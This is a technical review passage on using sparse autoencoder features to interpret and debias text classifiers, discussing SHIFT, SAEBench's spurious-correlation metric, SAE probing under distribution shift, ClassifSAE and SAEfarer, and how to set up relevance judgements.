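Across SAEs, the scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81. The judge also found that most features selected by the gender probe were interpretable, especially in the highest-scoring SAEs. The quick version without the filter is therefore a reasonable substitute for ranking SAEs.

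The correlation does not show that the judge's decisions were right or that using the judge improved debiasing. The correlation would be perfect even if the judge lowered every SAE's score by the same amount. The version without a judge needs gender labels, so it cannot replace the judge when nobody knows what the unwanted signal is.

The judge made a clearer difference in a related test, which ablates the features that matter most to one class and checks whether the probes for other classes stay accurate. Without the judge, an untrained SAE with random weights did fairly well on this test. Karvonen and colleagues think this was because about 9,000 of its features were active at once. The versions of the test with and without the judge began to agree only after training had made the SAE sparser. Reading the features can therefore expose an SAE that scores well with meaningless features.

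### Spurious correlation removal in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes the test in a larger set of benchmarks for SAEs, under the name spurious correlation removal (SCR). SCR uses the same score but selects features with a probe for the unwanted label, so no person or language model judges their relevance. A high SCR score means that a few removable SAE features contain most of the gender signal, but people might still be unable to recognise those features as being about gender.

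The experimenter chooses how many features to ablate. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the usual choice is 10, and the standard runs cover 2 to 500. The result also depends on the probe's batch size and on the penalty that keeps its weights small.

SCR may not be reliable enough for rankings such as the one on Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page, which lists the Matryoshka type as the best of seven types of SAE on SCR when 20 to 200 features are active at once. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* checked how much the scores vary between random seeds, whether they match the truth for synthetic SAEs, and whether they separate SAEs at different stages of training. At its usual settings, SCR failed more than one of these checks, and the paper recommends against using it to evaluate SAEs.

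*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) reports SCR for both the biographies and the Amazon reviews, with 2 to 100 features ablated.

### Later attempts to remove gender features

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested whether better SAEs would improve SHIFT. They gave the SAEs for Pythia-70M extra training on text that resembled the biographies. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 76.0% to 88.5% before the probe was retrained, but the difference almost disappeared afterward.

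Muhamed and colleagues used labels from the balanced set to choose the features, without human judgement. However, their figures for the ordinary SAEs are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgements. If Muhamed and colleagues reused those figures, part of the 12.5-point gain may come from the change in how features were chosen.

Their other experiment shows how much SHIFT depends on the SAE. When they kept only an eighth of each ordinary SAE's features, worst-group accuracy after SHIFT was 48.6%. A judge cannot reject a gender feature that the SAE does not contain, so poor debiasing does not necessarily mean the judgements were bad.

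Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, studied stereotypes in the language model Gemma-2-9B itself. They compared features chosen by their effect on the output with features chosen by their correlation with a demographic group. Ablating the features chosen by effect reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising names. Ablating those chosen by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education. Choosing which features to remove by their effect is therefore not always best.

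*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) again used the task of classifying professors and nurses. Its method, CircuitLasso, trains a sparse linear classifier on the features of one SAE and ranks those features by the size of their weights. A person then identifies the gender features and sets them to zero.

Yin and colleagues find out what a feature responds to by reading texts that activate it, then changing a word to see whether the activation disappears. One feature in GPT-2 small had an activation of 1.35 on "himself", which dropped to zero when they replaced the word with "him". This checks whether an explanation is accurate before anyone uses it to judge relevance.

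The judge's question also differs from the one in SHIFT, where Marks and colleagues asked whether a feature was relevant to occupation. Yin and colleagues, like the annotator in FIND, look for features associated with gender.

The table gives occupation accuracy on the balanced set, with the worst group in brackets.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% (24.4%) | 69.6% (4.1%) | 70.8% (23.4%) |
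| SHIFT | 88.5% (76.0%) | 72.8% (43.7%) | 77.1% (67.9%) |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% (75.8%) | 77.5% (50.5%) | 81.5% (69.8%) |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% (89.0%) | 94.2% (92.4%) | 96.0% (90.3%) |
| CircuitLasso, then retrained | 94.2% (88.7%) | 95.1% (92.9%) | 96.9% (91.5%) |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% (67.7%) | 90.1% (86.8%) | 94.7% (91.5%) |
| Oracle | 93.0% (91.4%) | 95.1% (91.7%) | 95.7% (90.5%) |

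On the Gemma models, ablation alone brought gender accuracy close to 50% but left occupation accuracy far below the oracle. Retraining raised occupation accuracy by 15 to 21 points. Perhaps the ablation left the classifier favouring one occupation, or the remaining occupation features had too little weight until the classifier learned to rely on them. Accuracy before retraining would have made the choice of features look much worse than it was.

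CircuitLasso selected features seven to eight times faster than SHIFT, but the reported times do not include interpreting the features. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso selected 59 features and SHIFT selected 71, so a person would still have had most of the interpretation work to do. Concept bottleneck probing requires a person only to name words related to the two occupations. On the same model, it came within about two points of the best occupation accuracy and matched the best worst-group accuracy.

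## A language model ranking features by relevance to the task

The judge that Karvonen and colleagues used rated each feature separately. Kantamneni and colleagues instead asked a language model to rank eight features by relevance to a task. They then trained probes on the highest-ranked features and tested the probes on texts that differed from the training data. A probe that relies on spurious features should do better on such texts without those features.

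### Testing probes on shifted data

The ranking was a small part of a study on whether SAE features make better probes than raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 tasks with two classes each, such as deciding whether a tweet expresses happiness or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They compared probes trained on SAE features from Gemma-2-9B with five ordinary kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations. Both used only the last token of each text.

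With plenty of training data, SAE probes scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the available methods slightly lowered average performance on new texts. They also didn't help when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

Eight tasks also had test texts that differed from the training texts in a known way. The team changed the language for three tasks. In three others, about historical figures, they altered how the names were written or replaced the figures with cartoon characters. The last two came from GLUE-X, a collection of harder versions of standard language tests. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these shifted texts.

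The ranking tested one of two possible explanations, that the probes rely on spurious features. The other was that the features have the right meaning but stop working when the texts change.

### Selecting and ranking eight features

The SAE had about 131,000 features. For each feature i, the selection step computes the difference between its average values in the two classes:

dᵢ = | (1/n₁) Σ fᵢ(x) over class 1 − (1/n₀) Σ fᵢ(x) over class 0 |

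Here fᵢ(x) is the feature's value at the last token of text x, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of training texts in the two classes. The eight features with the largest dᵢ go on to the next step.

The formula does not account for how much a feature varies within each class. Suppose one feature averages 3.0 in class 1 and 0.4 in class 0, so d = 2.6, and another averages 41 and 38, so d = 3. The second ranks higher even if its values in the two classes overlap almost completely.

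Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote a description of each selected feature, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. The prompt also included a description of how the test texts would differ and an instruction to rank features lower if they would be spurious under that change. The ranking therefore combines relevance with a guess about robustness, and it relies on information about future texts that someone deploying a classifier seldom has.

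Finally, the team trained eight probes per task, using the top-ranked feature alone, then the top two, and so on up to all eight.

A ranking avoids a problem with the BERT relevance rates, which depended on how strict the judge was. But it has no cutoff between relevant and irrelevant features, so it gives no relevance rate. One feature always ranks first, even if all eight are spurious.

### The "living room" task

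In this task, a probe has to tell whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". The shifted test used French translations. The table gives shortened descriptions and the AUC of each feature on its own.

| Rank by o1 | Description | AUC, English | AUC, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mentions of living rooms or parlors | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Indoor settings and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
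| 3 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Locations within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | Places, attractions and travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 7 | Technical terms from computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | Objects and materials related to scientific experiments | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The order looks sensible from the descriptions. A lenient yes-or-no judge might accept the first four features, giving a relevance rate of 50%, while a strict one might accept only the first, giving 13%.

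According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the ranking roughly follows the features' AUC on French texts, which o1 never saw. This holds for the first seven features, where the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.75. But the last-ranked feature has the highest French AUC. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.17, and a random order would do at least that well about a third of the time. The team did not investigate this feature further, but they suggest that its description may be poor or that the French test may have a spurious cue of its own.

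The French figures are also imprecise. Each shifted test had 300 examples, so an AUC in this range has a standard error of about 0.03 if the classes were equal in size. With that much error, the four highest values are practically tied.

The seventh feature is the strongest evidence for the ranking. It performed second-best of the eight on English texts, so someone selecting features by performance would have kept it. But its description has nothing to do with living rooms, and o1 ranked it near the bottom. On French texts, it did no better than guessing.

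### Keeping only the top-ranked feature

Using only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised AUC on the shifted texts by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

The third task was to recognise politicians among historical figures. The main text contradicts itself here, because it reports that AUC "increases" by 0.077 after pruning (removing the lower-ranked features) but concludes that the task needs all eight features. The appendix reports that pruning failed on this task, and according to the plot's caption, two datasets improved and one did not. AUC must therefore have been 0.077 higher with eight features than with one.

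| Task | Change in AUC from eight features to one |
|---|---|
| "Living room" | +0.024 |
| QNLI | +0.052 |
| Politicians | −0.077 |

The three changes average zero. If pruning were as likely to hurt as to help, at least two of the three tasks would still improve half the time.

The politician result doesn't prove that the task needs all eight features. Two or three might be enough, or o1 may have ranked the wrong feature first.

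Even where pruning helped, it recovered little of the accuracy lost to the shift. The top feature for "living room" had an AUC of 0.64 on French texts, so the probe with eight features must have had about 0.62, compared with nearly 1 for the top feature on English texts. Pruning closed about 6% of that gap. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that spurious features are not the main reason SAE probes do badly on shifted texts.

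The gains also may not have come from judging relevance. The feature that o1 ranked first for "living room" also had the highest AUC on English texts, so it could have been chosen without any descriptions. Four of the eight features, used alone, did better on French than the probe with all eight, so a random pick would have produced some improvement half the time, although o1's pick was well above the average single feature (0.56). A probe with eight weights can fit details of the English texts that do not carry over to French, so using fewer features may help regardless of which ones are kept.

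The team picked these three tasks because SAE probes did poorly on them, so it is hard to generalise from them to the other 110. A stronger test would use all eight shifted tasks and compare o1's ranking with a random one and one based on AUC in the training language. It would also run o1 with and without information about the shift. The sae-probes benchmark package, which is derived from the study, could be a starting point.

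Generalisation is a good test of relevance only if the shift in data breaks the spurious correlations and preserves the real ones. FIND's web pages about atheism met this condition because they lacked the contributors' names but kept the subject's vocabulary. Translation into French changes almost every word, so relevant features can fail along with the spurious ones.

### A relevant feature that fails in French

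The top-ranked "living room" feature is an example of this. The team had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and measured the feature's activation on each version. The feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and not active at all on the French one.

That evidence supports the second explanation for the probes' failures, that a feature can have the right meaning and still not work on the new texts. It doesn't fully explain this feature's AUC of 0.64, though, because a feature that didn't activate on any French sentence would have an AUC of 0.5. This one must respond to something else in the sentences.

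Claude's description did not mention that the feature depends on the language, and neither did GPT-4o's description of the same feature in another part of the study. Although o1 had the information that the test would be in French, the description did not show that the feature would fail there. The explaining model can't detect such a limit if the texts used to write a description are nearly all in English.

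### Descriptions that do not explain a feature's success

In a separate analysis, Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the single most useful feature for each of the 113 datasets. They took the 128 features with the largest difference in averages, trained a probe on each one alone, and had GPT-4o describe the best one.

They report that most of these descriptions were either relevant to the task or visibly spurious, but they give no counts, so we can't compare the relevance rate with BERT's. They list 19 cases they found interesting, sorted into groups. Some of these cases are below, with shortened descriptions.

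| Task | Description of the best feature | AUC | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Well-known actors and film industry personalities | 0.830 | Fits the task |
| Fake news | Conspiracy theories and secretive organizations | 0.968 | Clever |
| Headlines from Obama's presidency | Strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation | 0.782 | Potentially spurious |
| Questions about causes | Questions, particularly those beginning with "Why?" | 0.947 | Potentially spurious |
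| Short texts | Mathematical or programming notation | 1.000 | Text length |
| Clickbait | Events, activities or items in particular locations | 0.967 | Imperfect description |
| Places in the United Kingdom | Professional roles, locations and organizations | 0.978 | Imperfect description |

Some of the groupings are debatable. Questions about causes often begin with "why", so many judges would call that feature relevant. The fake-news feature has a plausible description, but the feature could lead a classifier to reject an accurate report about a conspiracy theory.

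o1 ranked the clickbait feature fifth for "living room". Claude and GPT-4o independently described the feature in terms of particular places and activities, which suggests that the description fits the texts that activate it most. But the description doesn't explain why the feature recognises clickbait almost perfectly. The feature may also respond, more weakly, to a style of writing common in clickbait, which a description based on the strongest activations would miss.

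The feature for short texts also separated the positive texts from the negative ones in the three AG News tasks from the first section. Its perfect score on a task about length supports the view that length was the cue in the AG News tasks too. News topics alone could hardly produce this result, because a single feature can place one topic at the top of its range and another at the bottom, but it cannot separate each of three topics from the rest of the same collection. The difference in length probably arose when the team assembled the positive and negative texts for each task.

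A judge can also reject a spurious feature without identifying the flaw in the data. The feature that separated human-written from machine-written texts by their final punctuation was described as "statistical or numerical data and measurements", so anyone relying on that description would have searched the texts for numbers rather than checking their punctuation.

### Label errors and simpler methods

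A feature can also be useful where it disagrees with the labels. CoLA is a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature from a larger SAE was active on ungrammatical text and had an AUC of 0.76. When the team read the sentences that activated it despite being labelled grammatical, many looked ungrammatical, such as "He will can go".

Three language models then voted on 1,000 CoLA sentences. Their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels, compared with 13% in an earlier check of the collection by native speakers.

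The 25% may be too high. The models also voted against "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is literary but grammatical. They may be treating unusual sentences as errors.

On the sentences where the vote and the label differed, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than a probe with 128 features did, and the probe did better than logistic regression on raw activations. This comparison favours methods that learn the labels less closely, because a classifier that reproduced every CoLA label would score zero on these sentences. Across all test sentences, the three methods had about the same accuracy.

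Ordinary logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences. "An example of these substances be tobacco" was among the top five for both methods. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude in the published version that simple methods gave results similar to those that had first seemed to favour SAEs.

Separate, readable features may still be useful in practice. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, the study's lead researchers, write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that finding such problems was considerably easier with existing SAE tools. They also expect their simpler method to miss a spurious cue that is only the second or third most important. An ordinary probe combines all its cues into one score, so the texts with the highest scores may reveal only the strongest cue. A ranked list of features could show the others, but the study gives no example of this.

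### Later evidence and objections

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also reported a negative result in 2025. SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data.

In a reply to that work, Marks, who had co-developed SHIFT, disputed that sparse probing tests whether SAEs represent concepts crisply. The "living room" feature illustrates this objection, because the French test would count against it even if it represents an English phrase very precisely.

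The choice of layer could also matter. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because ordinary probes did best there. Commenters on Subhash and Josh's post agreed that this could somewhat favour those probes, though one doubted the effect would be large. Another layer might have a "living room" feature that works in several languages, but nobody in the study looked for one.

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, argues in *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* that recent evaluations, such as the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, may undervalue SAEs because they use clean labels and little distribution shift. The criticism is only partly fair, since Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels in one test and used texts with distribution shift in another.

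Researchers have also tested whether interpretable features are useful for steering, which means amplifying a feature to change what a model writes. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models. When they selected the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance was about zero and sometimes negative. This evidence is indirect, because steering is a different use from classification and interpretability is not the same as relevance to a task.

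## Measuring a feature's link to the classes from the classifier's behaviour

Several descriptions in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues did not explain why a feature worked, including the description of a feature that recognised clickbait almost perfectly. Researchers can avoid relying on descriptions by recording which texts activate a feature and what the classifier does with those texts.

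Two recent systems help measure a feature's link to the classes from the classifier's behaviour. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ClassifSAE, which learns a small set of features for one classification task and then ablates them one at a time. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a visual tool for comparing a feature's activations with the classifier's predictions and errors.

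### How ClassifSAE learns its features

Le Bail and colleagues start with a language model that already classifies texts. They train an SAE from scratch on the task's dataset, using the activations of one token per text. For models that write out the label, this is the token just before the label. For BERT, it is a special token whose activations the model uses for classification.

The SAE can use ten features at a time. Le Bail and colleagues reserve 20 of its features for the task and train a small linear classifier alongside the SAE. This classifier must reproduce the language model's decisions from the reserved features alone. Training minimises the sum

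L = λ₁L_SAE + λ₂L_class + λ₃L_sparse

where the λs are weights and the three terms are as follows.

- L_SAE measures how far the SAE's reconstruction is from the original activations. It also includes a small correction that discourages features from becoming permanently inactive.
- L_class is −log p, where p is the probability that the small classifier gives to the label chosen by the language model.
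- L_sparse penalises features that are active on too many texts.

The small classifier has to match the language model's label even when that label is wrong. If the model labels a sports story as world news, the reserved features must account for the mistake.

The third term penalises a feature for being active on more than a set share of the texts. With a limit of 10% and a batch of 500 texts, a feature can be active on 50 texts without penalty. If it is active on 60, its ten weakest activations count towards the loss. Le Bail and colleagues added this term because some features were active on a very large share of the texts and largely duplicated each other.

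Joint training could produce features that suit the small classifier but don't affect the language model's own decisions. Le Bail and colleagues therefore measure causal influence by running the language model's remaining layers instead of the small classifier.

### Assigning a feature to a class

ClassifSAE assigns each feature to the class whose texts activate it most strongly on average. The score of feature j for class c is

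s_c(j) = average activation of j on texts of class c / average activation of j on all texts

Suppose a feature's average activation is 0.9 on sports articles and 0.1 on each of the other three AG News classes. The classes are equal in size, so the overall average is 0.3. The feature scores 3.0 for sports and 0.33 for each of the others, and ClassifSAE assigns it to sports.

This method assigns a class to every active feature, even one that scores 1.05 for sports and just under 1 for every other class. The scores are therefore more informative than the assigned class.

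FIND assigned each feature to a class using the weights in the classifier's last layer, which show which way the feature pushes the prediction. A feature's average activation shows only where the feature occurs, not whether it affects the prediction.

### Measuring the effect on the prediction

To measure influence, Le Bail and colleagues replace the original activations with a reconstruction from the 20 reserved features and run the rest of the model. They then set one feature to zero, run it again and compare the two predictions. They use three measures:

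- the label-flip rate, which is the share of texts whose predicted label changes;
- the change in accuracy;
- the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities.

If the probabilities for the four news classes go from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the TVD is 0.2. The predicted label has not changed, so the flip rate would not reflect this effect.

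Each measure has a global version, averaged over all texts, and a conditional version, averaged over only the texts that activate the feature. If a feature is active on 2% of texts and removing it changes the label for half of those texts, its conditional flip rate is 50% but its global rate is 1%. The conditional version is better for checking whether a rare feature matters when it is present, and the global version for measuring how much the classifier depends on it overall.

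These tests are meaningful only if the reconstruction preserves the model's decisions. Le Bail and colleagues check this with recovery accuracy, the share of predictions that stay the same when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. In their main experiments, ClassifSAE's recovery accuracy ranges from 91% to 99.9%.

A high conditional flip rate can be misleading. With a Llama model that classified the sentiment of tweets, the features of an ordinary SAE had the highest rate for that dataset, almost 29%, but the SAE's reconstruction alone had already changed about 30% of the predictions.

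### Measuring coherence without a judge

Le Bail and colleagues consider human ratings hard to reproduce and LLM judges too sensitive to prompt wording. They instead measure interpretability with ConceptSim, the average cosine similarity between the texts that activate a feature, using embeddings from a separate model.

Clustering the feature's values separates real activations from faint ones before the first measure is computed. A second measure, SentenceSim, tests whether texts that share more of their five strongest features are also more similar.

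ConceptSim does not measure relevance to the task, so a feature that activates on articles about volcanoes would score well even in a classifier of film reviews. ConceptSim could also undervalue sentiment features, because embeddings reflect a text's subject as well as its tone. Two enthusiastic reviews of very different films may have less similar embeddings than an enthusiastic and a hostile review of the same film.

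### Results for topic and sentiment tasks

The later experiments cover seven language models and four datasets. The datasets are AG News, IMDB (long film reviews), and two sets of tweets from TweetEval, one labelled for sentiment and the other for offensive language.

The table averages the published figures over the seven models. HI-Concept is an earlier method that trains its concepts to affect the prediction. Independent component analysis (ICA) splits the activations into statistically independent parts that are active on every text, so its ConceptSim is close to the similarity of any two texts in the dataset.

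| Dataset | Classes | Flips, ClassifSAE | Flips, HI-Concept | Flips, ordinary SAE | ConceptSim, ClassifSAE | ConceptSim, ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 19.8% | 34.2% | 4.2% | 0.149 | 0.062 |
| TweetEval Sentiment | 3 | 14.3% | 14.0% | 10.1% | 0.154 | 0.118 |
| IMDB | 2 | 10.4% | 29.2% | 5.6% | 0.307 | 0.299 |
| TweetEval Offensive | 2 | 9.3% | 6.6% | 7.8% | 0.236 | 0.208 |

The flip rates cover only texts that activated the removed feature. On AG News, removing one ClassifSAE feature changed the label of about one in five such texts, roughly twice the rate for IMDB. AG News also had far more relevant explanations than SST2 in the BERT experiment. These results might suggest that topic classifiers rely on clearer features than sentiment classifiers.

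The number of classes explains the flip rates just as well, because the rates are lower when there are fewer classes. With 20 features, each class has about ten in a two-class task, so the others can often make up for a missing one, but only about five in a four-class task. A fair comparison would need a topic task with two classes or a sentiment task with four.

The flip rates also depend on a classifier's confidence. The models classified only 65% to 73% of the sentiment tweets correctly, and a classifier that often has low confidence probably changes its label more easily. Confidence would affect TVD less.

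The ConceptSim values differ more clearly between tasks. On AG News, texts that share a ClassifSAE feature are about 2.4 times as similar as those that share an ICA component. On IMDB, they are only 3% more similar. The IMDB features may be less coherent, or they may track opinions that barely show up in the text embeddings. Le Bail and colleagues do not test which.

On IMDB, the flip rate for ClassifSAE also varies between models, from 2% for GPT-J to 22% for Llama. On AG News, it stays between 14% and 24%. Each of these figures comes from one training run, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

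HI-Concept has larger effects than ClassifSAE on AG News and IMDB, but its features are active on many more texts. For Pythia-1B on AG News, an average HI-Concept feature is active on 48% of texts, compared with 8% for a ClassifSAE feature. Features active on so many texts are hard to describe in a few words. Le Bail and colleagues see this as a trade-off between influence and interpretability. They also report that ClassifSAE needs up to 83% less training time.

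### Features that duplicate each other

For DeBERTa-v3 on AG News, three methods found features that score almost the same on every measure except their effect. One of the methods, ConceptSHAP, looks for concepts that together preserve the classifier's decisions.

| Method | Texts that activate an average feature | ConceptSim | Conditional flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 26.5% | 0.124 | 0.3% |
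| ConceptSHAP | 25.7% | 0.125 | 0.8% |
| HI-Concept | 25.9% | 0.124 | 81.3% |
| ClassifSAE | 9.7% | 0.137 | 23.6% |

Each AG News class makes up a quarter of the dataset, so many of the features from the first three methods are probably active on one whole class each. Someone reading the texts that activate such a feature would find only sports, or only business, and judge the feature relevant. Yet removing a feature of the ordinary SAE barely changes the classifier's behaviour.

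A likely reason is that several features carry the same information. Le Bail and colleagues tested this with Pythia-1B by removing all the features assigned to one class at once. Removing only some of a class's features reduced accuracy less for the ordinary SAE than for ClassifSAE, but removing all of them reduced it about equally for both.

A feature with no effect of its own can therefore still belong to a group that the classifier needs. Ablating the group's features one at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them matters. Similarly, disabling FIND's lowest-rated features did little harm until the best ones were disabled too.

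In a separate comparison, also with Pythia-1B on AG News, Le Bail and colleagues removed ClassifSAE's additions one at a time. Training with the small classifier mainly increased the effect of individual features, while the limit on activation mainly increased ConceptSim.

### Inspecting features with SAEfarer

Kerrigan and colleagues do not train the SAE to fit the classes. Their main example is an existing BERT model trained on AG News. The SAE has 6,144 features, eight of which can be active on each token. An article counts as activating a feature if at least one of its tokens does.

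For each feature, SAEfarer builds a confusion matrix, a table that counts the activating articles by predicted and true class. A user can then rank the features by any cell of the matrix or by a total. Suppose a feature is active on 200 articles with these labels:

| True class | Predicted Business | Predicted Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 120 | 6 |
| Sci/Tech | 24 | 50 |

In this invented case, 12% of the articles are Sci/Tech articles that the model classified as Business, so the feature would get 12% in a ranking for that error. In a ranking by overall error rate, it would get 15%. Such percentages can be misleading for rare features, because a feature active on three articles gets 67% if the model happens to misclassify two of them. SAEfarer shows how often each feature is active, which helps a user notice such cases.

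The most detailed example is a feature for sports statistics. Its page in SAEfarer shows four things:

- excerpts from the articles that activate it most strongly, with the active tokens underlined;
- a box where the user can type a new sentence and see whether the feature responds;
- the confusion matrix, in which the activating articles are mostly sports articles that the model classified correctly;
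- a plot of the model's average probability for each class at different levels of activation.

Kerrigan and colleagues read the feature's meaning from the excerpts. In the plot, the probability of sports is high at every level of activation. This could be because the feature strongly supports sports, but the plot would look the same if the model ignored the feature. An article with match statistics also has team names, players and results, any of which could be enough for the model to recognise it as sports.

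Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show correlation, not causal influence. Setting the feature to zero in these articles would test whether the model needs it. A small effect would not be surprising, given the duplicate features in the ordinary SAEs that Le Bail and colleagues tested.

### Features tied to errors

Kerrigan and colleagues show a feature associated with Sci/Tech articles that the model misclassified as Business. SAEfarer colours its confusion matrix by the difference from the whole dataset, so a user can see that this error is more common when the feature is active.

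This association has several possible causes. The feature might push the model towards Business, or it might just be active on articles that are hard to classify. An article about a software company's profits, for example, could reasonably carry either label. The label in the dataset could also be wrong.

Five PhD students who study interpretability or explainability each spent 30 minutes exploring the AG News classifier with SAEfarer. Some found features with high error rates where the model's confusion seemed reasonable, but they could not tell whether the model or the label was wrong because SAEfarer showed only a few words around each active token. They asked to see the whole article.

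The short excerpts also made it harder to check what a feature meant. When a user copied an excerpt into the test box, the activations could differ from those in the original article, because they also depend on words outside the excerpt. Participants could not interpret some features at all. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest that a better-trained SAE would have fewer of these.

Weak activations cause another difficulty. One feature responded most strongly to nuclear weapons and more weakly to international conflict in general. Another responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle and more weakly to the word "shuttled" in an unrelated article. Because the confusion matrix counts every activating article equally, it may cover a much broader set of articles than the excerpts a user reads to learn the feature's meaning.

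### When the description and the measurement disagree

Le Bail and colleagues describe a misclassified story that resembles the dateline module in the invented newspaper example. The story was about Lithuania beating the United States in Olympic basketball. AG News labels it as sports, but Pythia-1B classified it as world news. Three ClassifSAE features were active, two belonging to sports and one to world news.

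Le Bail and colleagues used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each word contributes to a feature's activation. The world-news feature responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the mark of the news agency Agence France-Presse. They suggest that the model had learned to associate this mark with world news because it is common there, and conclude that the feature's high activation led to the wrong label.

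A judge who read "the letters AFP" would rightly call that description irrelevant to news topics, although the feature seems to have decided the outcome. If the description were "world events" instead, the judge would accept it and miss the problem. ClassifSAE's class assignment would not expose it either, because the feature is most active on world news. Finding the problem required looking at the words behind one activation. Le Bail and colleagues do not report what the model predicted for this story with the feature switched off, which would have tested their conclusion directly.

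Many of the ordinary SAE's features for DeBERTa-v3 probably have the opposite mismatch, where the description fits but the feature has little effect. Research on models that generate text has clearer individual cases. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that responds to the word "primary" and similar tokens. It scores 0.82 on the paper's measure of how well a feature's strongest inputs match its meaning. But amplifying it did not meaningfully steer the model's writing, and at high strength the model repeated "school". Amplifying a different feature, chosen for its effect on the output, produced coherent text.

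*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found a similar problem with automatic descriptions in general. Descriptions based on the texts that activate a feature failed to capture its effect on the model's output. Descriptions based on the words the feature makes more likely captured this effect better, and combining both kinds worked best overall.

For a classifier, the equivalent of those words is a list of the classes that become more or less likely when the feature is present. The label-flip rate and TVD measure only the size of a change, so they don't give this list. A feature assigned to world news could have a large TVD because it makes sports, or even world news itself, less likely. Reporting the change in each class's probability would show whether a feature supports the class ClassifSAE assigned it to.

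Neither Le Bail and colleagues nor Kerrigan and colleagues report how often descriptions and measured effects disagree. They would need a relevance judgement for each feature, and neither group collected any. Le Bail and colleagues have most of what they would need. They measured effects for up to 560 features (20 for each of 28 combinations of model and dataset), and they had GPT-4 write two keywords, such as "Cybersecurity-Spam", for each feature they illustrated.

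However, GPT-4 wrote these keywords from the task's own texts, so checking whether they fit the class ClassifSAE assigned the feature to would be more informative than checking whether they fit the task as a whole. Even that check could fail for sentiment. If a feature activates on happy tweets about concerts, the keywords might mention only the concerts, and a judge would see no link to the positive class.

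## How to set up and check a relevance judgement

To find out how often descriptions and measured effects disagree, researchers need a relevance judgement that others can repeat. The BERT experiment had no random baseline and no published rule for judging relevance. Newer studies provide written rules and some checks against human judgements, but several of those checks cover tasks other than judging relevance.

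### Choosing the form of the question

| Form | Question to the judge | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is the explanation related to the task? | A relevance rate | Hides doubtful cases |
| Graded labels | How closely is it related? | A relevance rate for each possible cut-off | Judges may understand the labels differently |
| Ranking | Which explanation is most closely related? | An order | Something comes first even if nothing is relevant |
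| One question about the classes | Which class does it suggest? | A match or mismatch with the classifier's weights | Negative weights need separate treatment |
| Categories | Which category fits best? | A count of each kind of module | Someone has to draw up the categories |

With graded labels, the relevance rate depends on the cut-off. Suppose a judge labels 25 explanations and gives 8 "Yes", 5 "Probably", 6 "Maybe" and 6 "No". The relevance rate is 32% if only "Yes" counts, 52% if "Probably" counts too, and 76% if "Maybe" also counts. Researchers should choose the cut-off before they see the labels, and publish the count for each label so that readers can apply a different cut-off.

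A question about the classes, such as FIND's five-point question, is the most demanding form because the answer can contradict the classifier. Any comparison of the answer with the classifier's weights has to account for their sign. For example, a module for football could reasonably have a large negative weight for business, so a judge who answers "sports" has not found a mismatch.

Categories can show what the irrelevant modules are about, while a plain "No" would not distinguish a grammar feature from one that nobody can interpret. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models see connections in unrelated information. They sorted SAE features into categories such as character names, positive behaviours and grammatical structure, and used "Uncategorized" for features without a well-supported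 interpretation.

### A written rubric for each task

*Less is Enough* has the most detailed published rubrics for judging relevance. Its method finds features that a training dataset does not activate, then has a language model write new examples that activate them. Only features related to the task are worth this effort, so GPT-4o mini judges their relevance. The features come from an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

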